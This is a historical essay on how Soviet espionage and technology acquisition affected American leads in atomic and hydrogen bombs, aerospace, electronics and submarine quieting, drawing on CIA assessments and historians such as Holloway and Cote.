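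Gordin has argued that espionage may have saved no time, although it removed much of the uncertainty. If the designers had to wait for plutonium and the reactor builders had to wait for uranium, then having the bomb's design in 1945 did not bring the test any closer. The dates fit this fairly well, since the test came about a year after the Urals reactor received its fuel. But the argument assumes that the Soviets would have had their own design ready by 1949, and that the stolen papers dealt only with the weapon. Soviet spies also supplied reactor data and information on plutonium. If these kept Kurchatov from choosing a bad reactor design or a chemical process that did not work, they saved time on plutonium production, the stage that set the project's pace.

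Rodric Braithwaite, a former British ambassador in Moscow, writes in *Catching Fuchs*, his History Today review of a biography of Fuchs, that Fuchs brought the Soviet bomb forward by six months to two years. This estimate covers Fuchs alone, while Holloway's covers all the spies together. It ought to be lower, because without Fuchs the Soviet Union would still have had Hall's account of the plutonium bomb.

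In the 1990s, Soviet scientists and intelligence officers began to argue publicly about how much espionage had helped the bomb project. Soviet governments had always maintained that their scientists received no help from intelligence. After the Soviet collapse, former intelligence officers claimed that their information had produced the bomb, and Shamberg complains that some books called them its fathers. *The Khariton version* (Khariton and Smirnov, 1993) rejected this claim. In the same issue of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, *Dividing the glory of the fathers* (1993) presented new material from a Russian intelligence colonel, Vladimir Barkovsky. According to Braithwaite, the scientists published secret records to prove their point, and freely admitted that the intelligence had helped them avoid false trails but left many questions for them to answer. Russia's foreign intelligence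 service eventually took a similar position. The Moscow Times' *Ex KGB* quotes the service's deputy head, Vyacheslav Trubnikov, as saying that nobody could just look at an atomic bomb and copy it.

The physicists and the intelligence service were both defending their reputations, so their most reliable statements are those that went against their own interests. Khariton admitted that his group copied the American bomb, and the intelligence service conceded that the physicists did most of the work. These statements rule out the extreme positions, but neither gives an estimate of the months saved.

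All of these estimates leave out the spies but assume that the United States still bombed Hiroshima, which shocked Stalin and proved that such a weapon worked. Holloway told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that the Soviet project was expanding during the war but was not a high priority. If the United States had kept the bomb's existence secret, the delay might have been much longer than two years, but it could not have done that and also used the bomb.

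The most defensible estimate seems to be that the stolen plans saved the Soviet Union one to two years. That is a fifth to a third of the lead the United States would otherwise have had, and the lower figure is no more than the time Kurchatov said the German uranium saved.

### The hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen bomb gets much of its energy from fusing light atoms, and it needs an atomic bomb to set it off. Fuchs knew what Los Alamos thought about the hydrogen bomb in 1946, and he attended the laboratory's secret conference on it that April, two months before he returned to Britain. When he confessed in January 1950, many Americans concluded that the Soviet Union had the secret of the hydrogen bomb too. Four days after the written confession, Truman ordered work on the weapon to continue, and six weeks later he approved an all-out programme.

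The hydrogen bomb design Fuchs had seen did not work. Edward Teller, its chief advocate, wanted to use an atomic bomb to heat one end of a long cylinder of liquid deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and expected the reaction to spread along it. In 1950 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and his colleagues found that starting the reaction would take enormous quantities of tritium, a scarcer form of hydrogen. For each kilogram of tritium they made, reactors had to give up making about 70 kilograms of plutonium, enough for more than a dozen atomic bombs. Ulam's group also found that the reaction would probably lose heat faster than it produced it, and die out. Ulam and Teller came up with the successful design in early 1951, nearly five years after Fuchs had left. It depended on compressing the fuel, which the older design did not do. *The H-Bomb* (Hirsch and Mathews, 1990) quotes a secret 1952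 history in which Bethe wrote that "every important point of the 1946 thermonuclear program had been wrong". He thought the Russians had wasted their effort if they had followed Fuchs.

Documents that Russian archivists have published since then complicate this. In 1948 Fuchs gave his Soviet contact a design that he and the mathematician John von Neumann had worked out in 1946. It used radiation from an atomic bomb to squeeze a small amount of fuel, which resembles part of the later solution, but the rest of the device was still Teller's cylinder. Kurchatov did not find the solution in it. But more than a year before the first Soviet atomic test, he and a colleague told Beria that the material would help them and used it to propose a full hydrogen bomb programme. Until then, as Physics Today recounts, the managers had concentrated on the atomic bomb and allowed only a small group to study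 fusion. So Bethe was probably right that the design was misleading, but it also persuaded the Soviet leadership that the Americans were serious. The time this saved is even harder to estimate than for the atomic bomb, because it is unclear when the Soviet leadership would otherwise have ordered the work to start.

Hirsch and Mathews suggest that the real secret escaped in debris from the first American hydrogen bomb test, in November 1952. A skilled laboratory could tell from the debris's composition that the fuel had been strongly compressed. Vannevar Bush had wanted the test postponed, partly for this reason. Bethe thought that the three years between the American test and the Soviet one in 1955 were about what it would take to analyse the debris and build a bomb, but he said he could not prove it. A capable team could also plausibly have found the answer alone in three years, so the interval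 doesn't favour either explanation. The evidence about Britain is better, because Bethe said British scientists had told him they got the idea from debris of the 1955 Soviet test, samples of which the United States had given them.

| Country | First atomic test | First true hydrogen bomb test | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | 1952 | 7 |
| Soviet Union | 1949 | 1955 | 6 |
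| Britain | 1952 | 1957 | 5 |
| China | 1964 | 1967 | 3 |
| France | 1960 | 1968 | 8 |

Some histories date the Soviet hydrogen bomb to August 1953, which would cut the American lead from three years to nine months. Bethe, who chaired the committee that analysed the fallout, held that the 1953 device was not a true hydrogen bomb. Access to secrets does not obviously explain the later entries in the table. France tested an atomic bomb four years before China but got the hydrogen bomb after it. Bethe blamed this partly on French methods of collecting fallout and on the American refusal to share samples. He called China's speed a puzzle to which he had no solution.

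### Korea, and whether a year or two mattered

Braithwaite thinks that a gain of six months to two years was insignificant in a nuclear confrontation that lasted for decades. He would be right if every year of the Cold War had mattered equally. The counterargument is that the Soviets gained this time just before the Korean War.

Stalin had turned down earlier requests from Kim Il-Sung, the North Korean leader, for help invading the South, but he agreed in early 1950, and the invasion began in June. Burr writes that the bomb emboldened Stalin, and cites the Russian scholar Evgueni Bajanov, who found that Stalin had become more confident of the Communist bloc's strength. By this argument, Stalin would have refused again if the Soviet Union had not tested its first bomb until 1951 or 1952, and a war that killed millions might never have started.

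The theft can have led to the Korean War only if it saved more than about half a year, since Stalin approved the invasion five to eight months after the test. Holloway's estimate is well above that, the low end of the range for Fuchs alone is close to it, and on Gordin's view the spies had nothing to do with Korea. The bomb must also have been decisive for Stalin, which is doubtful. The Communists had won the Chinese civil war in 1949 and could now support North Korea, and American troops had left the South that summer. Either change might have been enough to persuade him without the bomb. According to Burr, the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable weapons at the end of 1951 and did not produce them in quantity until 1953, so in June 1950 Stalin could hardly have fought a nuclear war with the United States. He may have thought that one successful test would make Washington more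 careful, but the evidence for that is thin.

The early test had clearer effects in Washington. According to the foreword to Shamberg's study, American strategy after 1945 was based on expecting the nuclear monopoly to last about a decade. The monopoly's end in 1949 was one reason for NSC 68, the April 1950 government paper that called for massive military spending. Stalin had kept the test secret to avoid provoking such a buildup.

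## The Soviet system for collecting Western aerospace and electronics technology

In the 1940s the Soviet Union got its atomic secrets from a small number of spies, most of them Communists. By the 1970s it collected Western technology through a permanent bureaucracy with an acquisition list, a budget and an annual report on the results. The CIA's secret paper *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982) describes this system, and a public version for Congress followed two months later. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) updated the public version with far more figures.

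### From request to annual report

A typical request came from a weapons designer under one of twelve industrial ministries, such as aviation, electronics or shipbuilding. He asked for a Western document or piece of equipment that might help him solve a problem. The request went to the Military-Industrial Commission (VPK, from its Russian initials), which supervised the development of all Soviet weapons. Its members were ministers and other heads of the defence industries.

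The VPK turned the requests it approved into formal requirements. Each one included a description of the item, a priority code, a maximum price and the collector assigned to get it. Many also named the firm that had the item, and some named the person. In the late 1970s three ministries jointly asked for computer memory of the kind used in cruise missiles. The VPK gave the request its "most critical" code, allowed 170,000 rubles and assigned it to the KGB. A few years later it allowed 4.5 million rubles for an American machine that tested memory chips. The collectors got the machine, and Soviet engineers saved several hundred man-years of work by copying its design. The VPK set aside about half a billion rubles a year for such purchases, a sum the American analysts valued at $1.4 billion.

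The two intelligence services, the KGB and the GRU, did most of the collecting. The KGB's science and technology department, Directorate T, had about 1,000 officers, nearly 300 of whom worked abroad in groups called Line X. Most were trained scientists, and they posed as science attachés, trade officials or engineers inspecting goods that a Western firm was making for the Soviet Union. The GRU had no such specialists, but all of its roughly 1,500 officers abroad collected technology along with their other duties. It probably met two to ten times as many collection requirements as the KGB for several ministries, including those for missiles and radar.

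Four civilian bodies also collected for the VPK: the Ministry of Foreign Trade, the Academy of Sciences, and the state committees for science and technology and for foreign economic relations. The intelligence services of Eastern Europe took on VPK requirements too, often in return for economic concessions to their countries. Westerners were less suspicious of them than of the Soviets, and some faced fewer travel restrictions. William Bell, a radar specialist at Hughes Aircraft in the United States, spied for the Polish service from 1978 to 1981. The American analysts estimated that his material advanced Soviet radar by about five years.

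The State Committee for Science and Technology processed the collected material and monitored how the industries used it. Each ministry then estimated the material's value to its projects, in rubles and in time. The VPK combined these estimates in a yearly report to the government and the Communist Party's Central Committee, with copies for the headquarters of the collecting agencies.

Alongside this system, which mostly sought single samples and documents, the Ministry of Foreign Trade and the intelligence services bought production equipment in bulk. Western export controls covered much of it, so they used private traders who set up dummy companies and falsified licences. The best known was Richard Mueller, a West German who at one time had more than 75 firms. In late 1983 Swedish and West German customs officers seized part of a shipment of advanced American computers that he was sending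 to the Soviet Union through South Africa. Illegal trade also supplied the machine tools that Soviet shipyards used to make quieter submarine propellers.

### What the Soviet accounts recorded

The figures in the 1985 assessment are mostly the Soviet ministries' own, taken from internal records that Western governments had obtained. The American government did not name its source, but the records are of the same kind, and from the same period, as those a KGB officer gave France in 1981 and 1982. The government published the figures to make a case for stricter controls on exports to the Soviet bloc, which the assessment calls for at its end. The Secretary of Defense, Caspar Weinberger, released it. Gates (1985), in *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates*, sent copies to a conservative think tank, a Senate aide and a writer. Gates, then the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, remarked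 that they might find the graphics and style familiar, which suggests that the CIA had written the assessment.

The main totals cover the Soviet five-year plan of 1976 to 1980:

| VPK programme, 1976–80 | Soviet figure |
|---|---|
| Requirements fully satisfied | over 3,500 |
| Of these, judged most significant | 5 to 10 percent |
| Pieces of equipment acquired | more than 30,000, about half of them used |
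| Documents acquired | over 400,000, about a fifth of them used |
| Savings in research costs | 1.4 billion rubles |

In the early 1980s the VPK issued more than 3,500 requirements a year, and the collectors satisfied about a third of them. The Office of the Secretary of Defense called the programme a Soviet success story but also took the unfilled two-thirds as a sign that Western security was having an effect. The number of requirements was growing by about 15 percent a year, which could mean that the designers were pleased with what they got or that they were falling further behind.

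About 90 percent of the roughly 100,000 documents acquired each year were unclassified, although companies or governments restricted the use of some. The remaining 10,000 or so were classified. Of the small group of acquisitions that the Soviets judged most significant, about 70 percent were probably classified, embargoed or under some other government control. The assessment does not give separate figures for open, purchased and stolen material. The intelligence services and their allies helped to fulfil 60 to 70 percent of all requirements and about 90 percent of the most significant ones. The Academy and the two state committees helped with about 20 percent of all requirements but only about 5 percent of the most significant.

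These shares show only that open sources supplied most of the volume and secret or restricted sources supplied most of the value. They do not measure how much the Soviets stole, because intelligence officers also collected publicly available material. For instance, the KGB and the GRU got credit for useful papers from open conferences on radar and optics.

The assessment's best-known claim is that over 5,000 Soviet military research projects a year benefited from Western technology in the early 1980s, up from over 4,000 in the late 1970s. Most of these projects reached a higher technical level as a result. The collectors' material shortened or eliminated research stages in more than a thousand projects a year, changed the technical approach in about a hundred and prompted several hundred new projects. Projects close to completion saved up to two years, and those at an early stage up to five.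 Research on a new generation of fuzes for cluster weapons, for example, took two years less.

The programme's budget of half a billion rubles a year comes to 2.5 billion over five years, but the ministries reported saving only 1.4 billion. The comparison is rough because the VPK may not have spent its whole budget, and the reported savings covered only some of the acquisitions and excluded capital costs. The American analysts warned that the savings figures might be biased, because Soviet managers tended to exaggerate them, but judged the figures conservative overall.

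Politicians and journalists cited much larger savings than the CIA or the Soviet ministries did. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Moscow's Technology Parasites* (1984) reported estimates, given to Congress, that Western technology had saved the Soviet Union far more than $100 billion in military research. The CIA's secret paper of 1982 had put the savings at hundreds of millions of dollars. The Soviet ministries reported savings of about 400 million rubles, or $640 million, for 1980, and at that rate saving $100 billion would have taken more than 150 years.

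According to the 1985 assessment, the time the Soviet Union needed to field an advanced weapon had stayed about the same, which matters more for the length of the American lead than any of these totals. If that is correct, Soviet designers mostly used the years they saved to build better weapons, and saving five years on a radar did not mean that a fighter arrived five years earlier.

### Missiles, radars and a shuttle

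The Soviets made one of their quickest copies by reverse engineering a captured Sidewinder, a heat-seeking air-to-air missile that entered American service in 1956. In the usual account, a Taiwanese fighter fired the missile at a Chinese aircraft in September 1958, and it lodged in the aircraft without exploding. China gave it to the Soviet Union, and a Soviet copy, which NATO called the Atoll, was in service by about 1961. The American lead was therefore about five years, but the Soviets needed less than three once they had the missile.

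The Soviets relied on documents for fighter radar. The new American radars could pick out a low-flying aircraft against the ground and guide a missile to it, a capability the Soviets badly wanted. According to the 1985 assessment, documents on the F-18 fighter's radar provided the technical basis for its Soviet counterparts. Soviet officials estimated that these documents had saved about five years and 35 million rubles. The Soviets also obtained documents on the F-14 and F-15 radars, and used some of this material to design jamming equipment and a new missile.

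The assessment does not name the Soviet fighters. If they included the MiG-29, which entered service in 1983, the Soviet Union was about seven years behind the F-15 but level with the F-18, which became operational the same year. The Soviets had studied an American radar while its makers were still bringing it into service, so the American lead with any one design could be close to nothing. But the United States had fielded radars of this type in the mid-1970s, several years before the Soviets did.

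The Soviets needed little spying to learn about the space shuttle. From the mid-1970s to the early 1980s, NASA documents and studies it funded were their most important unclassified source on aerospace. These covered the shuttle's airframe, materials, flight computers and engines, and included computer programs for analysing the design. The VPK was willing to pay more than 50,000 rubles for papers on the control system. William Casey, the director of the CIA, called the Soviet shuttle a virtual copy of the American one.

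The American shuttle first flew in April 1981. The Soviet one, Buran, made its only flight in November 1988, without a crew. The two looked alike, but the Soviet engineers put the main engines on the launch rocket instead of on the shuttle, so they had to design and test a large part of the system themselves. The United States kept a lead of seven and a half years even though its government had published much of the information about its shuttle.

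| American system | Soviet counterpart | Years between | Main source of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sidewinder missile, in service 1956 | Atoll, in service about 1961 | about 5 | a captured missile |
| C-5 transport, first flight 1968 | An-124, first flight 1982 | 14 | stolen plans |
| F-15 fighter, in service 1976 | MiG-29, in service 1983 | 7 | radar documents |
| Space shuttle, first flight 1981 | Buran, first flight 1988 | 7 | published documents |

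According to the CIA, Soviet intelligence is believed to have stolen the plans for the C-5, a giant American military transport, early in its development, and the plans contributed to a similar Soviet aircraft, later named the An-124. If the Soviets had the plans before 1968, they took at least fourteen years to use them. The plans did not give them the engines. The CIA said another Soviet transport, the Il-76, was smaller because Soviet designers had been unable to develop or steal the technology for large Western engines.

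Resemblance alone is poor evidence of theft, because aircraft with similar jobs tend to look similar. The CIA thought the Il-76 looked much like the Boeing 747, and that Soviet designers had probably sped up their work by getting documents on the 747. But the Il-76 first flew in March 1971, only two years after the 747, and its wing is on top of the body, while the 747's is underneath. The evidence on the fighter radars is much stronger, because it comes from what Soviet officials wrote to one another.

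### The Farewell documents

Vladimir Vetrov, the KGB officer who spied for France, had trained as an engineer. The KGB sent him to Paris in 1965 to collect technology. In 1970 he crashed his car while drunk, and Jacques Prévost, a senior employee of a French electronics firm, helped him hide the damage from his superiors. Prévost also worked with the DST, the French counterintelligence service. Vetrov then returned to Moscow, where he evaluated the material that Line X officers sent from around the world. According to *Farewell Dossier* (Oleson 2024), he missed France, had grown disillusioned with Soviet life, and may have held a grudge over his career. In 1980 he contacted Prévost and offered to spy.

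The DST had never run agents in Moscow. It first used a French businessman, then a military attaché and his wife, who exchanged shopping baskets with Vetrov at a market. The CIA supplied a camera disguised as a pen. From the spring of 1981 Vetrov, whose French code name was Farewell, handed over about 4,000 pages and identified 250 Line X officers. *Duping the Soviets* (Weiss, 1996) gives the total as 4,000 documents, which would be many more pages. In July 1981 President Mitterrand told President Reagan about the source.

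American officials had known that the Soviets were stealing technology, but not on what scale. According to Oleson, the papers showed losses of radar, computer, machine-tool and semiconductor technology, and even of a device for detonating American nuclear weapons. He also cites an analysis which found that Line X had met between two-thirds and three-quarters of its requirements. That is at least twice the success rate in the 1985 assessment, which covered all the collectors and counted year by year. The papers also showed that the Soviet Union was much further behind in computers than the CIA had thought.

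In April 1983 France expelled 47 Soviet officials, removing one of the largest Line X groups from Paris. Over the whole year, 25 countries expelled 141 Soviets, many of whom had held posts connected with the Ministry of Foreign Trade. The 1985 assessment forecast that the Soviet Union would respond by relying more on Eastern European services and hired smugglers. By April 1983, Vetrov was in a Soviet prison for a killing unrelated to espionage. The KGB later discovered his spying, and the Soviet authorities executed him.

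The United States also used the shopping list to pass flawed technology to the Soviets. In January 1982 Gus Weiss, an adviser on Reagan's National Security Council staff, suggested to Casey that American companies let the KGB obtain altered versions of some of the items it wanted. Chips would pass Soviet tests and later fail. Reagan approved the plan, and according to Oleson the goods included defective turbines, misleading stealth designs and corrupted factory software. Even if the Soviets found out, Weiss expected them to lose time retesting everything they had stolen, as Beria's physicists had in the 1940s.

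The damage from this operation is hard to judge because most of the evidence comes from Weiss and his friends and colleagues, and some of it is wrong. For example, Oleson's list includes a rejected NASA design that the Soviets supposedly used for a shuttle that never flew. The Soviet shuttle, Buran, did fly, and Soviet engineers had worked from NASA documents for years before the operation began.

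The most famous claim is that doctored control software blew up a gas pipeline in Siberia in 1982. Thomas Reed, who had served on Reagan's National Security Council staff, published the story in 2004, and Oleson presents a deliberate attack on the gas supply as fact. But a retired KGB officer from the region replied to Reed that the explosion he knew of that year was small and caused by bad construction. The story remains contested, and no Soviet records confirming it have come to light.

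### The lag in electronics

The Soviets collected more in electronics than in any other field, but by the mid-1980s they were still years behind. Over about a decade they acquired more than 2,500 major pieces of Western chipmaking equipment, including 30 machines for growing silicon crystals and 99 furnaces in a single year in the early 1970s. The CIA estimated in 1982 that the equipment, if combined, could meet all the Soviet military's needs for high-quality microelectronics.

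American officials agreed that the gap had narrowed but gave different dates for when it was widest. The 1985 assessment put the Western lead in microelectronics at 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s and four to six years in 1985. Air & Space Forces Magazine quoted Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, as saying in 1984 that the lead in computers and microelectronics had been 10 to 12 years in the mid-1960s and was now three to five. Perle attributed the change to Soviet theft over the past decade, so he or the magazine probably meant the mid-1970s. Neither estimate came with an explanation of how the lead was measured, and both came from officials who wanted tighter controls and so had a reason to stress Soviet gains. The 1985 assessment attributed most of the progress to the imported equipment. If that is right, this was the collecting's largest effect on any Western lead, though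 the Soviets were still about half as far behind as before.

Copying American computers kept the Soviet Union at least one design behind, because a country can't copy a design until its rival has finished it. In 1969 the Soviet Union and its allies began to develop a family of computers called Ryad, modelled on the System/360, which the American company IBM had announced five years earlier. Copying a design that already worked and had sold in large numbers removed much of the risk and saved a good deal of labour. But IBM went on to the System/370, and in the mid-1970s the VPK was asking the KGB for technical papers on that.

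Microchips raised the same difficulty. Most Soviet chips were based on Western ones. One was a modified version of Intel's 8080A processor, and its makers included the American part number in their own. Casey said that some Soviet copies reproduced the flaws in the American samples. Copying worked while a chip was simple enough for engineers to trace by hand.

The 1985 assessment rated Soviet basic research as adequate but engineering and production as weak. Its analysts blamed poor incentives, rigid bureaucracy, isolation from the West and excessive Soviet secrecy. Such problems generally make stolen designs hard to use, and collecting more Western technology could not fix them. The analysts expected the gap in microelectronics to widen again. To copy the next generation of American and Japanese chips, Soviet engineers would have to trace hundreds of thousands of connections, understand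 how they fitted together and master more complicated manufacturing steps.

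## How the Soviet Union learned to build quiet submarines

From about 1960 to 1980, American forces could usually hear Soviet nuclear submarines from far away, while American submarines were much harder to hear. This was one of the longest American leads of the Cold War. It then shrank quickly, and writers usually blame two leaks. An American navy radioman sold the Soviets cipher keys that let them read the US Navy's messages, and a Japanese and a Norwegian company sold them smuggled machine tools for making quieter propellers. The Soviets learned from the messages that their submarines were easy to hear, but the machine tools could help with only part of that problem.

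### Why noise decides who finds whom

Radar hardly penetrates seawater, but sound can travel through it for hundreds of miles. A navy can search for a submerged submarine with active sonar, which sends out a pulse and picks up the echo, or with passive sonar, which picks up the noise the submarine makes. The active pulse weakens more because it has to travel there and back, and it alerts the submarine's crew. Passive sonar usually works at longer range and doesn't reveal the searcher. When two submarines meet, the crew of the quieter one will probably hear the other first and can follow it unnoticed.

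If sound spreads equally in every direction, its intensity falls with the square of the distance. Reducing a boat's sound output to a hundredth then cuts the range at which a listener can hear it to a tenth. In deep water, sound often stays trapped between layers and spreads mostly sideways, so its intensity falls roughly in inverse proportion to distance, and the same quieting could cut the range to a hundredth. Both are rules of thumb, because seawater also absorbs and scatters sound.

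A submarine's noise comes from the propeller, the machinery and the flow of water over the hull. A fast-turning propeller makes bubbles that form and collapse noisily, and each blade gives off a pulse as it cuts through the uneven wake behind the hull. Turbines, generators and pumps bolted straight to the hull make it shake. Steady tones from the blades and machinery are especially useful to a listener, who can pick them out of the background and often recognise the type of boat.

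Cote's *The Third Battle* (2000), a history of American anti-submarine warfare, shows how far such tones could carry. The US Navy had laid lines of microphones on the seabed in a network called SOSUS. In 1961 SOSUS stations on the American east coast followed an American missile submarine all the way to Britain. In July 1962 a station off Barbados detected a Soviet nuclear submarine as it passed between Greenland and Britain.

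American designers used SOSUS to find noise problems in their own boats. From the Thresher class of 1961 onwards, they mounted machinery on rafts, platforms that keep vibration from reaching the hull, and accepted a lower top speed in return for less noise. Much of the work was tedious. When the submarine Gurnard was louder than expected, the navy traced the noise to many small faults in parts that subcontractors had supplied and the shipyard had not checked properly.

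Robert Morse, an assistant secretary of the navy, told a House committee in 1965 that there were "no secrets or no real magic" in the technology. He expected the Soviets to take the same steps eventually. Cote argues that the Soviets were slow because they designed submarines without thinking enough about how an enemy would hunt them. The US Navy also took care not to show how much it could hear. Crews following up a SOSUS contact used only passive sensors, and they often practised on friendly boats or trawlers.

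So the United States was largely hiding a fact about Soviet submarines. Anyone who read the 1965 hearings could learn that American submarines were much quieter, but not that they could follow a Soviet missile submarine, sometimes for its whole patrol.

The second generation of Soviet nuclear submarines, which entered service from 1968, was still loud, and by some measures the American advantage had grown by the early 1970s. American specialists wrongly predicted that the Delta-class boat going to sea in 1976 would be quiet, and one official later said the mistake had lost them a lot of credibility. The Victor III, first deployed in 1978, was the first Soviet boat to surprise the U.S. Navy by being quieter than expected. Cote thinks it was probably the first to use rafts and other techniques from the Thresher, which would mean the Soviets adopted them 17 years after the Americans.

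The Akula, launched in 1984, came close to American boats in noise as well as in method. Its broadband noise, or sound without distinct tones, was close or equal to that of the Sturgeon class of 1967 and the early Los Angeles class of 1976. That comparison puts the American lead at 8 to 17 years, but only the newest American boats were still clearly quieter. One participant recalled that "the entire Navy" had to deploy to keep track of a single Soviet submarine.

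### The Walker ring

In October 1967 John Walker, a US Navy warrant officer who was short of money, walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington and offered to spy. He worked at the headquarters of the Atlantic submarine force. According to USNI News' *The Navy's Biggest Betrayal* (2014), he brought a key list, which gave the next month's settings for one of the navy's cipher machines. Boris Solomatin, the KGB's station chief, saw that some of the other papers concerned submarines. He broke with KGB practice by personally talking to Walker for two hours, and Walker left with a few thousand dollars.

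A spy service that has both a cipher machine and its key settings can read the messages. In January 1968, Walker delivered a key list for a newer machine, the KW-7. Later that month, North Korea captured the American spy ship Pueblo, which had a KW-7 and its manuals on board. Within two days, a plane carried almost 800 pounds of cargo, presumably from the ship, to Moscow. The CIA's *Ultra and the Walker Case* concludes that the Soviet Union could decipher secure US Navy communications from 1967 to 1984. Vitaly Yurchenko, a KGB officer who defected in 1985, said the KGB had read more than a million messages.

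Walker recruited another radioman, Jerry Whitworth, and retired from the navy in 1976. He later brought in his brother and his son. The KGB was more careful than he was, and objected to new recruits. After the first weeks, its officers did not meet him for a decade, and they collected material only about twice a year. He went undetected until his former wife, who had known about his spying since the late 1960s, reported him to the FBI in November 1984. The agent who interviewed her noted that she had been drinking and recommended no follow-up. A supervisor found the report a month later during a routine check of inactive files. The FBI arrested Walker in May 1985, and he received a life sentence.

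Walker claimed that he had mostly supplied out-of-date key lists, and that the KGB never pressed him for current ones. USNI News doubts that many people believe this. Even if he was telling the truth, old key lists would have let the Soviets decipher any old messages they had recorded. That would not have helped much in a battle, but it could have shown them where American forces had been following their submarines.

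In 1975 the Soviet navy held worldwide manoeuvres that emphasised distant operations, but over the following years its exercises concentrated on protecting missile submarines close to home. The change puzzled American naval intelligence. According to Cote, the Soviets made it because the ring's information had shown them how vulnerable their missile submarines were. Cote writes that the American navy understood this when it broke the ring in 1981, but the arrests came in 1985, so the date is probably a mistake.

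The Soviets would have had good reason to keep the Delta boats at home even without a spy. From 1973 these submarines carried missiles with a range of at least 3,500 miles, so they could hit the United States without passing the SOSUS stations. In *Assessing harm from spying case* (1985), a press report published a few weeks after the arrests, intelligence experts said the government might never determine exactly how much damage Walker had done.

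### Toshiba, Kongsberg and CoCom

Western governments controlled sales of advanced machine tools through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), a Paris-based body that the United States and its allies organised in 1949. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) describes it as a gentlemen's agreement without a treaty behind it. The members kept secret lists of goods not to be sold to communist countries, and a government needed every member's consent to make an exception for the more sensitive goods.

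CoCom had about a dozen permanent staff and could not punish anyone, so enforcement depended on each member. Norway had six officials handling export licences, while the US Commerce Department's licensing office alone had 488. The members also disagreed about what to control, because Western Europe and Japan feared that stricter rules would damage their economies. In 1976 CoCom refused to let an American company sell metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union, although a French firm had already sold similar ones without asking for approval.

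In early 1980 a Soviet trade organisation, Tekmashimport, approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm with an office in Moscow. Wako Koeki brought in Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics company Toshiba. In April 1981, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014), Toshiba Machine agreed to supply four propeller-milling machines for $17.4 million. Each was two storeys high, weighed about 220 tonnes and could shape a propeller 30 feet across. The cutter could move along nine axes at once, which let it follow complex curves. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms manufacturer, supplied the computers that guided the cutters and software for designing propellers.

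CoCom did not allow its members to sell the Soviet Union machine tools with three or more axes. Toshiba Machine told the Japanese trade ministry that it was exporting a two-axis model to a Leningrad electric utility, but the real buyer was a Leningrad shipyard. Kongsberg told the Norwegian authorities that its computers were for simpler machines. No Japanese inspector questioned the licence or noticed that a different machine had left the country. Engineers from Japan and Norway travelled to the Soviet Union six times to install the equipment. In 1983 Toshiba Machine sold four five-axis propeller machines for another $10.7 million and described them as drilling machines.

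Japanese officials said Wako Koeki's Moscow manager exposed the sale. In December 1985 he threatened to reveal it unless someone paid him, and when nobody did, he wrote to CoCom. American defence officials said they had discovered the sale from a series of clues. A Detroit newspaper published the story in April 1987.

Japan banned Toshiba Machine from trading with the Soviet bloc for a year, at an estimated cost of over $100 million, and barred C. Itoh, the trading house that handled the export, from selling machine tools there for three months. Toshiba's chairman and president resigned, as did the president of Toshiba Machine, and police arrested two employees. Norway shut down Kongsberg's trading company and charged its manager with giving false information. In the United States, a member of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio in public. Multinational Monitor (1987) reported that the affair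 had weakened Americans campaigning for looser export controls.

### What the sale was supposed to have cost

A Pentagon official estimated that the machines had advanced Soviet propeller development by seven to ten years. He said the United States would have to spend $25 billion to $30 billion on anti-submarine warfare over the next fifteen to twenty years to compensate. Another estimate put the cost of modifying American detection equipment at more than $10 billion. King's College London reports that claims range from $1 billion to $100 billion and warns that the actual cost is hard to determine.

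The Pentagon figure was the cost of regaining the old American advantage, not the amount the Soviets had saved. Wrubel quotes it without a breakdown. The figure also includes spending that the sale did not cause. The US Navy had expected quieter Soviet submarines since the early 1960s, had started looking for ways to detect them then, and would have had to pay for much of this work anyway.

Estimates of the change in noise were just as imprecise. Senator Jesse Helms told the Senate that the West could once hear Soviet submarines from 200 miles away but could now hear them only from ten. By the rules of thumb for how sound spreads, the submarines would have to be between 20 and 400 times quieter for that to happen. King's College London repeats a claim that they became twenty times quieter, and an American magazine said in 1987 that the newest attack submarines were 100 times quieter than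 older ones. All of these figures could be true, but they describe whole submarines and do not show how much of the reduction came from the propeller.

### Did the machines make the submarines quiet?

Popular accounts often credit the machines with making Soviet submarines quieter. The National Interest's *The Creation of Acoustic Stealth Changed the Face of War* credits them with the Akula's much quieter seven-bladed propeller. An article in 國防譯粹 (2020), a Taiwanese journal of translated military writing, attributes the Victor III's quietness to technology obtained illegally from Norway and Japan. The dates rule out the second claim, at least for these machines.

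| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 1967 | Walker offers to spy |
| 1978 | first Victor III deployed |
| April 1981 | contract for the nine-axis machines |
| December 1983 | two nine-axis machines installed |
| 1984 | first Akula launched |
| Late 1984 | all four five-axis machines working |

The first Victor III was at sea three years before Toshiba Machine signed the contract. Admiral James Watkins, the head of the US Navy, told the Senate in 1984 that American ships could still detect it by listening for low frequencies, such as the beat of the propeller blades. One would expect this weakness in a boat built without the new machines. Cote infers that the Soviets had already quietened the machinery, leaving the propeller as the remaining source of noise.

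Blades that curve backwards give off weaker tones, and Cote says the Toshiba machines let the Soviets make them. The machines may have helped make the Akula quieter, but the timing is tight even for the Akula. Only two of the nine-axis machines were in place by the end of 1983. American officials later concluded that the yard used the nine-axis machines for aircraft carrier propellers and the five-axis machines for submarines. If so, the equipment was barely ready when the first Akula was launched and probably mattered more for later boats. The Pentagon's estimate implies that the Soviets would not have made such propellers until the 1990s without the sale, but the published accounts offer no evidence for this.

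The Soviets probably did most of the remaining work themselves. American officials had always expected them to, because quieting depended more on careful engineering than on any single invention. The main obstacles were cost and the Soviet system. The shipyards belonged to powerful ministries, and the navy had to persuade them to accept the expense and the strict checking of parts.

Walker's information could have given the navy the argument it needed. The National Interest's *Russia Can Thank Its Spies for the Victor III Submarine* credits him with the Victor III, and the timing is plausible, since ten years is long enough to design and build a new type of submarine. But the Victor III could have been quieter just because it was a later design. The case that Walker influenced quieting rests largely on American inferences, so nobody can say with confidence how many years he saved the Soviets.

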